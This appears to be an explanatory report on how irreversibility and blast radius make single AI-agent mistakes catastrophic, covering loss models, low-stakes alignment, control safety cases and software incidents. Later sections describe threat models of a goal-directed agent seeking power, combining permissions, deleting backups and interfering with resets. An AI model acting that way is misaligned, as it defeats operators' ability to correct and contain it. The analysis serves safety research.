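# Irreversibility and blast radius: when a single AI mistake becomes a catastrophe

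## What do irreversibility and blast radius mean?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, such as by running commands, changing data or sending messages. Some of its actions will be wrong. Most wrong actions do little harm because somebody notices and undoes them. Irreversibility and a large blast radius distinguish the more harmful ones. An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state, and its blast radius is everything it can affect before something stops it. These definitions are simplified, because both properties depend heavily on the agent's environment.

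### One tool call, step by step

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses much the same definition in its research on how people use agents, describing an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes agents by their observable side effects, so a system that writes files or sends messages over several steps counts as an agent, and a chatbot that only answers questions does not. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas an agent may have already acted on its mistake.

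Suppose an office worker types "clean up the old project files". The program that runs the agent sends this sentence to the model, along with a description of each available tool. The model responds with text in a fixed format that names a tool (here, one that deletes files) and the folders to delete. This request by an agent to a tool is called a tool call, and it is the smallest unit of action that anyone can permit, block or undo. No files have changed yet. The program then passes the request to the tool, which presents a credential, meaning a password or digital key that the worker or the employer supplied earlier. If the credential covers deletion, the tool deletes the folders. The model then receives a short report of success as new input, and the cycle starts again.

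No step in this chain tests whether the model understood "old" as the worker meant it. The file store checks the key, so it can't tell a mistaken deletion from a correct one when the key is valid. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) says that agents work with less human oversight than chatbots, which leaves them more room to misread what the user wanted. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets the model find and call tools based on the user's prompt. It adds that a human "should" always be able to deny a call, which in a technical standard is a recommendation rather than a requirement.

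Zhai and colleagues distinguish between a mistake's effects on the agent's context, the running record of what the agent has read and produced, and its effects on the world. A developer can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but can only sometimes restore the state of the world. If the worker erases the last hour of the agent's transcript, the folders will still be missing.

### Irreversibility

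Whether the folders can be restored depends more on the office than on the model. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change can supply the record, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to use it, and outsiders will still know what they saw. Many agents are also allowed to delete things that they have no power to restore.

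Requiring exact restoration is strict, and people often accept less. In practice, an action is irreversible if nobody has both the means and the right to restore the earlier state with an amount of time, money and effort they would accept. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on who holds a copy, who may restore it, how long restoring takes and who has already seen or acted on the change.

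An edit to a private file takes a minute to undo if the word processor keeps old versions. But if a colleague has added two pages since the edit, restoring the old version is a second mistake, because it erases the colleague's work. Waghmare and Sufi point out this problem.

An email is harder to undo, because the sender can delete the sent copy but the recipient still has the message and may have read it. The sender can still offer compensation, which is a second action that offsets the first without restoring the earlier state exactly, such as a correction, an apology, or a refund. How well this works depends on timing. A correction to a wrong invoice may settle the matter if it is sent within five minutes, but it won't if the recipient has already paid.

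Deleting the only copy of a database is a clear case of irreversibility, because nobody can restore the records, whatever their authority or budget. If another provider holds a backup, the same command from the same agent leads only to an afternoon of expensive recovery work. Even a mistake that can be reversed may cause permanent harm if recovery is slow. A hospital that needs four days to reload its patient records may get them all back, but it can't undo the treatment patients missed in the meantime.

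Published lists of irreversible actions disagree, mostly because their compilers assume different environments. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classifies sending communications and deleting or overwriting data as "irreversible", and work inside a sandbox (an isolated test environment) as "reversible". Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable and reserve "irreversible" for cases such as a settled payment or unique data deleted without a backup. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), a severity scale for tool-using agents, marks even adding text to the end of a file as irreversible, though a copy saved beforehand would make it easy to undo. A tool's name is therefore weak evidence of whether an action can be undone, and Waghmare and Sufi's five classes also depend on exactly what the agent asks the tool to do.

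Zhai and colleagues argue that how hard an action is to undo depends on the action, not on the model that took it. A more capable model may send fewer wrong emails, but it still cannot unsend the ones it gets wrong. Making actions easier to undo requires changing the tools or the order of the work.

### Blast radius

The term "blast radius" comes from explosives, where it means the distance from a detonation within which things are damaged. Engineers who run large computer systems borrowed it for the reach of a failure. *Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020) describes how this thinking developed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. In 2006, the company measured reliability as the percentage of time a system was available. Over the following years, its engineers paid increasing attention to how many customers an outage affected, and they called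 the effort to reduce that number "blast radius reduction".

The practice started with physical separation. In 2008 AWS introduced Availability Zones, which are groups of data centres, and no two zones share a building, power supply or core network. According to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018), this separation proved even more valuable against software errors than against power cuts. Staff often install a new version in one zone at a time, so a faulty version is less likely to reach the others.

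Isolation between parts of a system can fail, as it did at AWS on 21 April 2011. An incorrectly executed network change made 13% of the storage volumes in one zone unavailable. The affected storage servers tried to make new copies of their data, and each attempt required contacting a central control system. Attempts failed and were repeated until the requests overloaded that system. Because it served the whole region, which contained several zones, the outage also affected customers whose own zone had no fault. Brooker and colleagues say this outage inspired their new database, which they split into many independent cells, each serving a small subset of clients. In an example from AWS's *Use bulkhead architectures*, a service spreads 100 requests over ten cells, and when one cell fails, 90 requests go through as normal.

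Engineers also misjudge the blast radius. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter on deliberately breaking parts of a live system to find its weak points, describes how some experiments meant for a small share of users spread to many more until engineers used the emergency stop. The blast radius therefore depends on the ability to stop a failure as well as on the barriers that contain it. Tang (2024), in *Blast Radius Reduction for Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, treats the radius as having an extent in both time and space, where fast recovery limits how long a failure lasts and isolation limits how far it spreads.

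The blast radius of an agent's action is everything a mistake could affect before something stops it. The agent's credentials set the upper limit. Within that limit, the blast radius depends heavily on the details of the call. The same email tool can reach one colleague or the entire customer list, and the same delete command can remove one folder or the root of the drive. A file edit usually has only local effects, but an edit to a configuration file that a thousand servers load overnight can affect all of them.

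*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* grades reversibility and reach separately, which is sensible because an action can be reversible and still reach outsiders. Its scale, which it applies to actions that an attacker has induced, puts deleting a local file at level 3. Creating a calendar event is at level 2 if everyone invited is an insider, but at level 4 if the event includes an outsider, even though the scale counts the event as reversible. A reversible mistake that reaches outsiders can therefore rank above a permanent one whose effects stay local. That weighting is debatable, since it is far from obvious that a stray invitation is worse than a lost file.

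### The claim and the dispute behind it

Together, the two properties yield the claim that **a single mistaken action by an AI agent is catastrophic only if nobody can undo it and nothing limits how far its effects spread.** Effects are unbounded in this second sense if no limit in the surrounding system stops them before they reach everything of value that is exposed. Whether a catastrophe strictly requires both conditions has to be settled by formal argument, and the answer depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe.

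In this report, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of a society or larger. An irrecoverable loss to one firm or person is local, however complete. If an AI agent deletes the only copy of a company's database and the company folds, the loss is local because it is confined to the company. Deleting the only copy of a country's land register, by contrast, could count as a catastrophe. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses a lower threshold in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). He calls an event a catastrophe if it is so bad that we would not accept it even once, and gives the example of a self-driving car that speeds up in a residential street and hits a pedestrian. That is a sound standard for building a car, but it would make every fatal accident a catastrophe. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* examines several definitions of existential catastrophe, including one with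 a much higher threshold, the loss of humanity's potential.

Christiano also came close to the claim in *Low stakes alignment*, where he calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. This holds when the damage AI systems can do before their developers retrain them is small compared with everything at stake. He warns that even in a world where every big change had to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days, things could still deteriorate if people did not understand the steps. The claim about single mistakes does not cover this gradual deterioration, and limits on individual actions may do little to prevent it.

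Researchers disagree about how AI could cause a catastrophe. In the older account, a highly capable system pursues a wrong goal over time, and perhaps seizes power because power helps with the goal. The harm comes from the system's persistence, and any single action may look harmless. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the rival "hot mess" theory, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. If so, the failures to worry about would be mistaken actions that serve no consistent goal.

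In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2026) turned the theory into a measurement. They gave models the same task many times and split the error using the formula error = bias² + variance. Bias is error that repeats across attempts, as it would if a model steadily pursued a wrong goal, while variance is error that changes from one attempt to the next. In models from mid-2025, now well behind the best, variance made up a larger share of the error as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The team therefore expects some future failures to resemble industrial accidents. In their plain-language summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

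*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the result offers approximately no evidence about superintelligent systems, partly because a weak model can repeat the same wrong answer without having any goal. In the comments, the Hot Mess researchers conceded that they had overstated some implications and that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, but they defended the extrapolation to more capable systems.

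The critics have a point about the extrapolation, but the measurement has a more basic limit when the question is about single mistakes. It shows how errors vary between attempts, not how much damage any one error would do. Hägele and colleagues do note that averaging over many attempts cancels out scattered errors on exam questions, while actions in the world are often irreversible. An agent that has deleted a database, for example, cannot average that result with those of other attempts. Whether one incoherent action could cause a catastrophe therefore depends on what the action can affect and whether anyone can reverse it.

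The dispute also affects how much to rely on a safeguard. A barrier that contains every random mistake may still fail against a system with a wrong goal, because that system has a reason to look for a way around it.

### Four defences

Permission scoping gives an agent only the access its task needs and enforces that limit outside the model, so a call to delete the wrong folder fails because the agent has no valid key for it. Reversible action design builds operations so that their effects can be undone, for example by holding deleted files for thirty days before erasing them. A confirmation gate makes an action wait until a person, a rule or a second model approves it. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) describes how a "destructive" label on a tool can trigger this wait, while a tool labeled read-only by a trusted source might run without it. Rollback restores an earlier state after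 an action has taken effect, usually from a backup or version history, and works only if the mistake has not destroyed those too.

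## Does one mistake have to be both irreversible and unbounded to be catastrophic?

Almost. The argument for the claim is short:

1. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a society or larger.
2. If people can undo a mistake, the only harm left is the cost of undoing it plus whatever people suffered in the meantime, and this falls short of a catastrophe.
3. If a limit stops the effects of a mistake, the harm cannot exceed the value of what lies inside the limit, and this also falls short of a catastrophe.
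4. So a single mistake is catastrophic only if nobody can undo it and nothing limits how far its effects spread.

The argument is valid, but both premises about harm make an assumption about its size, and either assumption can be wrong. A mistake confined to one country can still devastate that country, so "bounded" has to mean that the effects stop well below the scale of a society. The assumption about reversible mistakes is harder to fix, because the harm people suffer during a slow recovery has no fixed limit. For example, patients miss treatment while a hospital restores its records.

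Whether an irreversible and unbounded mistake becomes a catastrophe also depends on what it damages. If an agent misspells a name in a public post that is widely copied, the error can't be undone or contained, but hardly anyone will care.

### The four combinations

| | A limit stops the effects | Nothing stops the effects |
|---|---|---|
| **People can undo it** | An agent renames the files in one team's folder, and the version history restores the names. | An agent sends a faulty setting to the payment software of every bank, and each bank can change it back. |
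| **Nobody can undo it** | An agent deletes the only copy of a firm's database. The loss is total but local. | An agent running a laboratory releases a self-spreading organism that nobody can recall. |

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) makes nearly the same distinction. It recommends ordinary cost-benefit analysis for localized harm that does not spread. It reserves the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act, for harm that could spread and cause widespread, irreversible damage. By that test, the lost database is a matter for ordinary risk management, however bad it is for the firm.

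In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats the two dangers separately. He argues that regulators should pay to keep their options open when they face an irreversible harm they know little about, and guard against the worst case when they face a possible catastrophe. The remedies for agents differ similarly. A second copy would have saved the database, whereas the faulty bank setting should have been released more slowly, perhaps one bank at a time.

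### A model of the loss from one error

A rough formula shows how the two properties combine:

**loss = min(V, r·t) · (1 − q) + c**

V is the value of everything within the mistake's reach. The damage grows at rate r for a time t until something stops it, so r·t is the damage by then. The formula takes the smaller of V and r·t because damage cannot exceed what is within reach. People later restore a share q of the damage, from 0 for none to 1 for all, and c is the cost of the repair plus the harm people suffer while they wait for it.

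Suppose an agent starts corrupting account records worth $200 billion at a country's banks. The figures here are invented. The damage grows by $10 billion an hour, and nobody stops it for 30 hours. That would come to $300 billion, but the damage can't exceed the $200 billion the records are worth. Nobody can restore the records and the clean-up costs $1 billion, so the total loss is $201 billion. Suppose also that any loss above $50 billion would be a catastrophe for this country.

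| Invented case (figures in $ billion, except q) | V | r·t | q | c | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence works | 200 | 300 | 0 | 1 | 201 |
| The agent can reach only one small bank | 2 | 300 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| An operator stops the agent after 12 minutes | 200 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Backups restore 99% of the damage | 200 | 300 | 0.99 | 1 | 3 |
| The agent can reach a tenth of the records, and backups restore 90% | 20 | 300 | 0.9 | 1 | 3 |
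| Backups restore 99%, but recovery takes three weeks | 200 | 300 | 0.99 | 80 | 82 |

A small reach, a quick stop or a nearly complete restoration is enough on its own to keep the loss far below the threshold. Two mediocre defences can also reduce the loss as much as one excellent defence, because their effects multiply, but only if the same mistake doesn't defeat both. An agent whose credential covers the live records may also be able to delete the backups, in which case a large V comes with a low q.

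The three-week recovery is a counterexample to the claim as usually worded. Almost all the records are restored, but for three weeks people cannot collect wages or buy medicine, and that harm alone exceeds the threshold. Counting the missed medicine as irreversible could save the claim, but it would make the irreversibility requirement nearly meaningless, since almost every mistake causes some loss that nobody can restore. A better version of the claim is that a limited reach or a high chance of restoration prevents catastrophe, *provided that c stays small*. The condition matters for reach too, because a control system worth $2 billion may keep a whole country supplied with power. Anyone estimating V should therefore include what depends on the system as well as the system itself.

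The formula is also too simple for mistakes with the widest reach. Taleb and colleagues point out that destroying all of something is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it. One reason is that recovery depends on what survived. A bank that loses its records can rebuild many of them from other banks' records, unless those banks have lost theirs too. A mistake can therefore become irreversible by spreading widely enough, so reach and irreversibility are not fully independent.

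The four defences act on different terms:

- Permission scoping lowers V. A cap on how many calls an agent may make per hour lowers r.
- Reversible action design raises q before the agent acts. It can lower c too, since a file that is still waiting for deletion is quick to bring back.
- A confirmation gate sets t to zero for the calls it stops and changes nothing for the calls it lets through. It makes losses rarer without making them smaller.
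- Rollback raises q afterwards, and a fast rollback lowers c.

None of them is mainly a way to shorten t once damage has begun. That takes monitoring and a stop button that works.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), US Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, propose a similar formula, adapted from the one banks use for bad loans. Expected harm is the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its blast radius. Severity is the size of the harm times (1 − recoverability), where recoverability is the chance of detecting the error in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. A team that detects 90% of errors in time and can repair 90% of those has a recoverability of 81%. This version includes the probability of an error, which a confirmation gate changes, but has no separate term for harm suffered before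 the repair. Nagaraj and Lee also warn against measuring all harm in dollars, because no defensible exchange rate converts an exposed customer record into money. One workaround is to apply the formula to each kind of harm separately.

They also prove that, under their assumptions, no amount of review or reversibility can replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. In their example, a catastrophe costs a firm at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.6% of an agent's sessions. The firm will accept an average loss of up to $2,500 across its worst 1% of sessions. But catastrophes make up more than half of that 1%, so the average loss there is at least about $29,700, however well the firm handles everything else. The firm can lower that minimum only by removing or reducing the agent's ability to take the catastrophic action.

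This result depends largely on the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. A confirmation gate is a review that tries to intercept it. The theorem is a good argument against relying on checks after the fact, but it leaves open whether gates work.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Christiano's formal definition of a low-stakes situation puts reach and irreversibility into one number. An AI system receives T inputs in a row and gives an output for each, while its developers keep retraining it on the new data. The definition then has four parts:

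- **U[t](y)** is the value people can expect overall if the system gives output y at step t and is aligned at every later step, meaning that it does what people want from then on.
- **ρ** (rho) is an upper bound on how much U[t] can differ between any two outputs. It is therefore the most that one bad output can cost.
- **k** is the latency, the number of steps before retraining on a decision can affect later ones. With k = 50, a system may repeat a mistake about 50 times before its developers can correct it.
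- **The goal** is to keep the system's total regret, meaning its shortfall against an aligned system, within O(ρk√T). The O means that the regret may be some constant multiple of ρk√T.

Because the bound grows with the square root of T, the average regret per decision shrinks. With invented values of $100 for ρ and 50 for k, and the constant set to one, the bound over a million decisions is 100 × 50 × 1,000, or $5 million, which is $5 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is $50 million, or 50 cents per decision. The system still makes mistakes, but less often as it learns.

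U[t] is calculated on the assumption that the system will give the aligned output at step t + 1. The expected value after its actual output at step t is therefore the same as the expected value of giving the aligned output at step t + 1. When the losses are added up over all steps, these intermediate values cancel, leaving the sum, over every step, of U[t] for the aligned output minus U[t] for the actual output. Each mistake counts once, at the step where it happens. If the training problem is convex (roughly, if the graph of the error is a bowl with a single lowest point), the standard training method keeps this sum within the bound. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, so Christiano argues that a similar bound is reasonable to expect but does not claim a proof.

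ρ also covers both properties because it assumes good behaviour afterwards. If an agent deletes a folder that an aligned agent could restore a minute later, the harm is a minute's inconvenience. If nobody can restore the folder but it held nothing useful, the harm is again close to zero. A large ρ requires an output that does a great deal of harm which later good conduct cannot repair. That includes harm suffered before the repair, because no later conduct can undo three weeks without wages. So ρ handles the slow bank recovery correctly, where the simple two-property claim fails. But ρ is less useful for deciding what to fix. An engineer who learns that ρ is too high still has to find out whether the trouble is the agent's reach, the missing backup or the slow recovery.

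In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) try to design a setting that meets the definition. An AI research agent works inside a data centre with no outside connection. It runs for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The agent can do as it likes with the computers inside, but nothing it does should last beyond the reset. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that this keeps the stakes low, assuming the security holds and the system is not extremely superhuman.

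A √T bound is no use when a single mistake could be fatal. If ρ is the value of everything a society has, a guarantee that total regret stays within several ρ doesn't rule out losing everything. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most learning methods with such guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable, and essentially work by trying everything. They prove that when some mistakes are irreparable, any method will in general either keep asking a mentor for help indefinitely or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, both the regret and the rate of questions can fall towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adopts the stricter target that total regret must approach zero as T grows, whereas Christiano's bound only requires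 it to grow more slowly than T.

### Ruin, option value and Sunstein's objection

Taleb and colleagues define a ruin problem as one where a risk has some chance of causing unrecoverable losses, as when a gambler loses everything and cannot place another bet. A small chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but anyone who accepts it because it is small would accept it again the next day. If each action has probability h of causing ruin, the probability of ruin over T actions is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at one in ten thousand, it is about 63% after 10,000 actions and over 99% after 50,000. An agent that handles thousands of tool calls a day would reach 10,000 actions within days.

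Ruin eventually becomes certain in this calculation because it assumes that h stays the same. If people learned enough from each action to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would never exceed about two in ten thousand, however many actions they took.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever, so no benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. This argument is weaker than the one from repetition, which doesn't depend on infinite harm. Doing nothing also carries some chance of ruin, and if both options risk infinite harm, comparing the harms doesn't help anyone choose. Taleb and colleagues partly answer this objection by treating some risks as practically zero, because the earth has survived natural variations for billions of years, but AI agents have no such record.

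Critics of the precautionary principle often object that nothing is completely safe and that people risk death whenever they cross a road. Taleb and colleagues answer that a pedestrian's fatal error does not spread to other pedestrians. This same reach condition keeps their principle from forbidding everything. They still use the principle to forbid many things, including most uses of genetically modified crops, but one can accept the distinction between contained and spreading harm without agreeing with them about the crops.

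Even an irreversible loss well short of ruin takes away future choices, which is easy to overlook. The classic source is Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. In their example, which Sunstein (2008) recounts in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, an authority must choose between preserving a redwood forest and opening it to logging before it knows the costs and benefits. Preserving the forest leaves both choices open and logging it does not, so the authority should count the lost choice as one of the costs of logging.

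Two decades later, Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set out the idea as a two-period model, which also fits an agent's deletions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent proposes to delete an old archive, which would save $30,000. Keeping the archive is worth $100,000 if the company turns out to need it, which has a 20% chance of happening, and nothing otherwise. A company that has to decide today would delete the archive, because keeping it is worth only $20,000 on average. But if the company waits a month and finds out whether it needs the archive, it has a 20% chance of gaining $100,000 and an 80% chance of gaining $30,000, for an average of $44,000. That is $14,000 more than it gains by deleting today. This difference is the option value, and the company should wait if a month's storage costs less than that.

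Fisher shows that this value is never negative and doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. It comes from the chance to learn something, so waiting is worth nothing if nobody will find out anything about the archive during the month. Likewise, a thirty-day hold on deleted files is useful only if somebody might notice within thirty days that the files are missing.

Sunstein raises the more basic objection that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Whether an act is irreversible then depends on how one describes it. An agent that sends a calendar invitation and withdraws it a second later has still sent it. If every act is irreversible in this sense, the claim that catastrophes must be irreversible is true but doesn't distinguish them from harmless mistakes.

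Sunstein's own answer is to ask how much a reversal would cost, and to treat irreversibility as something that makes a harm more serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody needs a special policy to prevent it. The loss formula gives the same result, because it multiplies the damage, V, by the share that is not restored. For the tooth, the share restored, q, is zero, but V is tiny, so the loss is tiny too. The objection therefore defeats any safeguard that sorts actions into "reversible" and "irreversible" by description alone, but not one based on the cost of recovery and the amount at stake.

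Sunstein also notes that both acting and failing to act can cause irreversible losses. A country can't recover the money it spends on cutting emissions, and it can't undo the climate damage that results from not cutting them. Similarly, if a hospital's agent must wait for approval before it pages a doctor, the delay may be the irreversible mistake. A rule of "never take an irreversible action without asking" doesn't account for the harm that waiting can cause.

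### Many small mistakes

Many small mistakes, each easy to undo, could also add up to great harm, whether one agent makes them or a thousand do. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates a version of this in which fifty purchasing agents work for one company and each may place orders of up to $50,000. On average, three-quarters of an order's value is recoverable. The company will tolerate $250,000 of unrecovered exposure in a day. Then a supplier's price alert gives all fifty agents a reason to buy at once.

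Every order passed its own check, yet the fleet broke the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. The checks were enough with ten agents, but with a thousand the total reached 48 times the limit. With a circuit breaker that halted the fleet once losses reached the limit, the total still ended at 2.2 times the limit if the breaker's information was 50 time steps old. A shared budget worked. It counted 52% of each order's value, a cautious estimate of what would be unrecoverable, and refused any order that would take the total over the limit. Exposure then settled at about half the limit for every size of fleet, although only 14% of the orders in the rush went through. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose the parameters, and they acknowledge that the budget can fail if someone misjudges the share to count or if losses are more closely linked than that share allows for.

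None of this strictly contradicts a claim about single mistakes, but it raises the question of what counts as one. If a thousand copies of a model make the same wrong response to the same alert, it makes more sense to treat this as one mistake whose V is the sum of everything the copies can reach. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion about agents that share a base model. The copies tend to fail together, so having many gives essentially none of the protection that a bank gets from spreading its loans across many borrowers.

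Counting this way deals with mistakes that share a cause, but not with the slow deterioration that Christiano warned about. Buhl and colleagues add a term to Christiano's bound that captures part of this problem. If a trained system still errs in a fraction ε′ of cases, total regret also includes ρε′T, which grows with every decision. With ρ at $100 and an error rate of one in a thousand, this term adds 10 cents per decision, and running the system longer does not reduce that amount.

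### An agent that looks for gaps

Every term in the loss formula so far is a fixed feature of the surroundings, so the formula fits accidents better than it fits an agent with a wrong goal. If a credential allows one dangerous command among ten thousand, random errors will seldom hit it, but a deliberate search may find it.

Nagaraj and Lee analyse the closely related case of an outside attacker who manipulates an agent. The attacker makes harmful actions more likely, hides the evidence needed for recovery, and gains wider access. Because these factors worsen together, multiplying their averages understates the expected harm. In their simulation, which used illustrative numbers, expected harm was 2.1 times what the separate averages implied. Attacks occurred in 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. An agent that pursued its own goal against its operators could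 likewise worsen these factors together.

This objection does not refute the claim, because deliberate harm still has to affect a great deal and be hard to repair before it becomes a catastrophe. But it does undermine any estimate of V and q made with accidents in mind. For a purposeful agent, V has to include what the agent could reach by combining permissions or finding unused ones, and q has to account for the possibility that the agent deletes the backups first.

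In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues assume pessimistically that every remaining error is as harmful as possible and that the errors may be part of a plan. They ask for evidence that an unacceptable outcome would need at least Z bad actions, and that the agent cannot manage Z of them before the next reset. The claim about single mistakes concerns the case where Z is one. Larger values of Z also matter if the agent is purposeful, because it can take several harmless-looking actions that only do damage together. Resets are meant to prevent this, but the agent might interfere with them, or separate copies might coordinate without communicating. Buhl and colleagues concede that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not fit a low-stakes setting.

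## Can a mistake with no goal behind it cause harm on a large scale?

An error can cause a large accident even when no agent is looking for gaps. Errors in ordinary software have cost a firm hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour, crashed Windows computers across a security company's customer base, and falsely reported a nuclear attack. None caused society-wide harm, but they show how one small mistake grows and what stops it.

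### Two bad software updates

On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital accidentally made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The trouble started on a single server, according to the US market regulator's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013). Knight's order-sending program, which split each customer's order into smaller ones, still contained an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

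In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly, but on the eighth the switch started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. Power Peg made about 19,000 trades for each of 212 customer orders.

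Knight had several chances to catch the error. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. Staff then made matters worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers. Those servers still held Power Peg, so they began to malfunction in the same way.

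By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. It could only unwind them through new trades, which is compensation rather than rollback. Popper (2012) reported in the *New York Times* that selling the shares cost Knight $440 million and threatened the firm's stability. The SEC later put the loss at over $460 million, or about 7% of the positions. Other investors also traded at distorted prices, some to their benefit. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by over 10%. The loss was huge for Knight but still local. In a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012), the SEC's chair said that automatic pauses in trading helped to limit the impact.

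On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows computers at many organisations at once. CrowdStrike's software runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends it files of new detection rules. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of rule had 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values to compare with them. For five months this did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the last field and the software never needed the missing value. Then a new rule required it, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist.

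CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule and used it successfully several times. The new file also passed the company's automatic check, which was written on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values. The earlier successes were poor evidence of safety because none had involved the faulty part.

Releasing the file in stages could have confined the error to a small group of customers, but CrowdStrike did not do so. The file couldn't copy itself, so the crashes were limited to Windows machines that ran the software and received the update. People could repair those machines. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), many were working again within hours, and about 99% were back online by 29 July. That was close to a full recovery, since the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week. Customers could not recover the working time they had lost.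 CrowdStrike now releases such files to successively larger groups and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

### A worm and a false alarm

The Morris worm of 1988 was partly deliberate. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a program that broke into computers and copied itself between them, to show how weak their security was. He did not intend it to multiply as fast as it did. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeals ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted the program to use little computing time and escape notice, so it checked whether a machine already had a copy before adding another. But he worried that administrators would block it by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven.

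That ratio was far too high. Suppose every machine within reach is already infected and each copy makes one attempt per round. One attempt in seven succeeds, so the number of copies grows by a seventh each round and doubles about every five rounds. Morris expected shutdowns to clear the copies, but machines were typically shut down only every week or two. The copies accumulated much faster than that and overloaded the machines.

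The internet had about 60,000 computers at the time, and nobody knows exactly how many the worm infected. The US Congress's audit office traced the usual figure of 6,000 to an estimate that a tenth of the machines at one university were infected (GAO, 1989). A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the number between 1,000 and 3,000.

Many sites stopped the spread by disconnecting from the network. Programmers at Berkeley had worked out how to halt the worm less than 12 hours after it appeared, but Spafford (1991) notes in *The Internet Worm Incident* that the disconnections slowed the delivery of their instructions. Morris and a friend also sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the message arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. Most sites were clean within two days. The worm destroyed no files, so the cost, which ranged from $200 to more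 than $53,000 per site, was mainly staff and computing time. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly different program could have erased files on every machine it infected.

The Soviet false alarm of 1983 could have ended far worse. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a period of high tension, with the United States openly planning to deploy new missiles in Europe. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The system had misread sunlight passing through high clouds, according to History Revealed's *The Soviet soldier who saved the world*.

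An alert had already gone automatically to the general staff's headquarters. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that Petrov decided within five minutes, largely on a guess, that the warning was false. According to Physics Today, he reasoned that a real attack would involve many more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellites. Ground radar would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, but it showed nothing.

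Nobody fired, so there was nothing to undo. Petrov may not have prevented a war single-handedly, since other people would also have had to act on the alarm. But the case shows why it helps to check a system against another that can't fail for the same reason. Sunlight on clouds could mislead the satellites without affecting the radar.

### How one error grows

Machine speed is the most obvious way such a mistake can cause large-scale harm. The SEC warned that without suitable controls, the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so stopping the orders after one minute would probably have saved most of the money. In the loss model, speed increases the rate of damage but not the agent's reach.

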